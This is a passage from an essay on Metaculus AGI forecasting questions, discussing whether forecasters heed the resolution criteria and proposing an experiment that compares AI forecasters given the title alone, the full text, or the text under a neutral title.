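Metaculus could use records it presumably already has to compare people who forecast on both AGI questions with those who forecast on only one, or people who have discussed a listed condition in the comments with those who haven't. If those who mention the model car assembly requirement gave dates several years later than the rest, the median forecast would probably be too early for the question as written. This second comparison would not be conclusive, because people who expect a long delay have more reason to mention that requirement.

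### Forecasters that always receive the text

Researchers at least know what an AI forecaster received. The prompt in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), adapted from a Metaculus template, gives the model the title, background, resolution criteria and fine print, and states that these specific criteria will determine the outcome. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tells the model to first "pin down what resolves the question" and warns that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero.

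Giving a model the criteria doesn't show that they change its forecast. To test this, a researcher could give the same model the strong question's title alone in one session and the full text in another. A third session could use the full text under a neutral title, such as "When will one system pass these four tests?" The difference between the last two forecasts would isolate the effect of the words "general AI". The researcher could repeat each version hundreds of times without carrying over memory between sessions. The model would need to run without web access so that it couldn't copy the Metaculus median, though it might still have learned an old median from its training data.

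The results would apply only partly to people, but they would give a useful comparison for the human forecast. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. If bots with the full text gave a much later date than the crowd, the crowd might be overlooking the model car requirement. The bots might also be too pessimistic about AI, which Alexander says is the one subject where both human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress every year.
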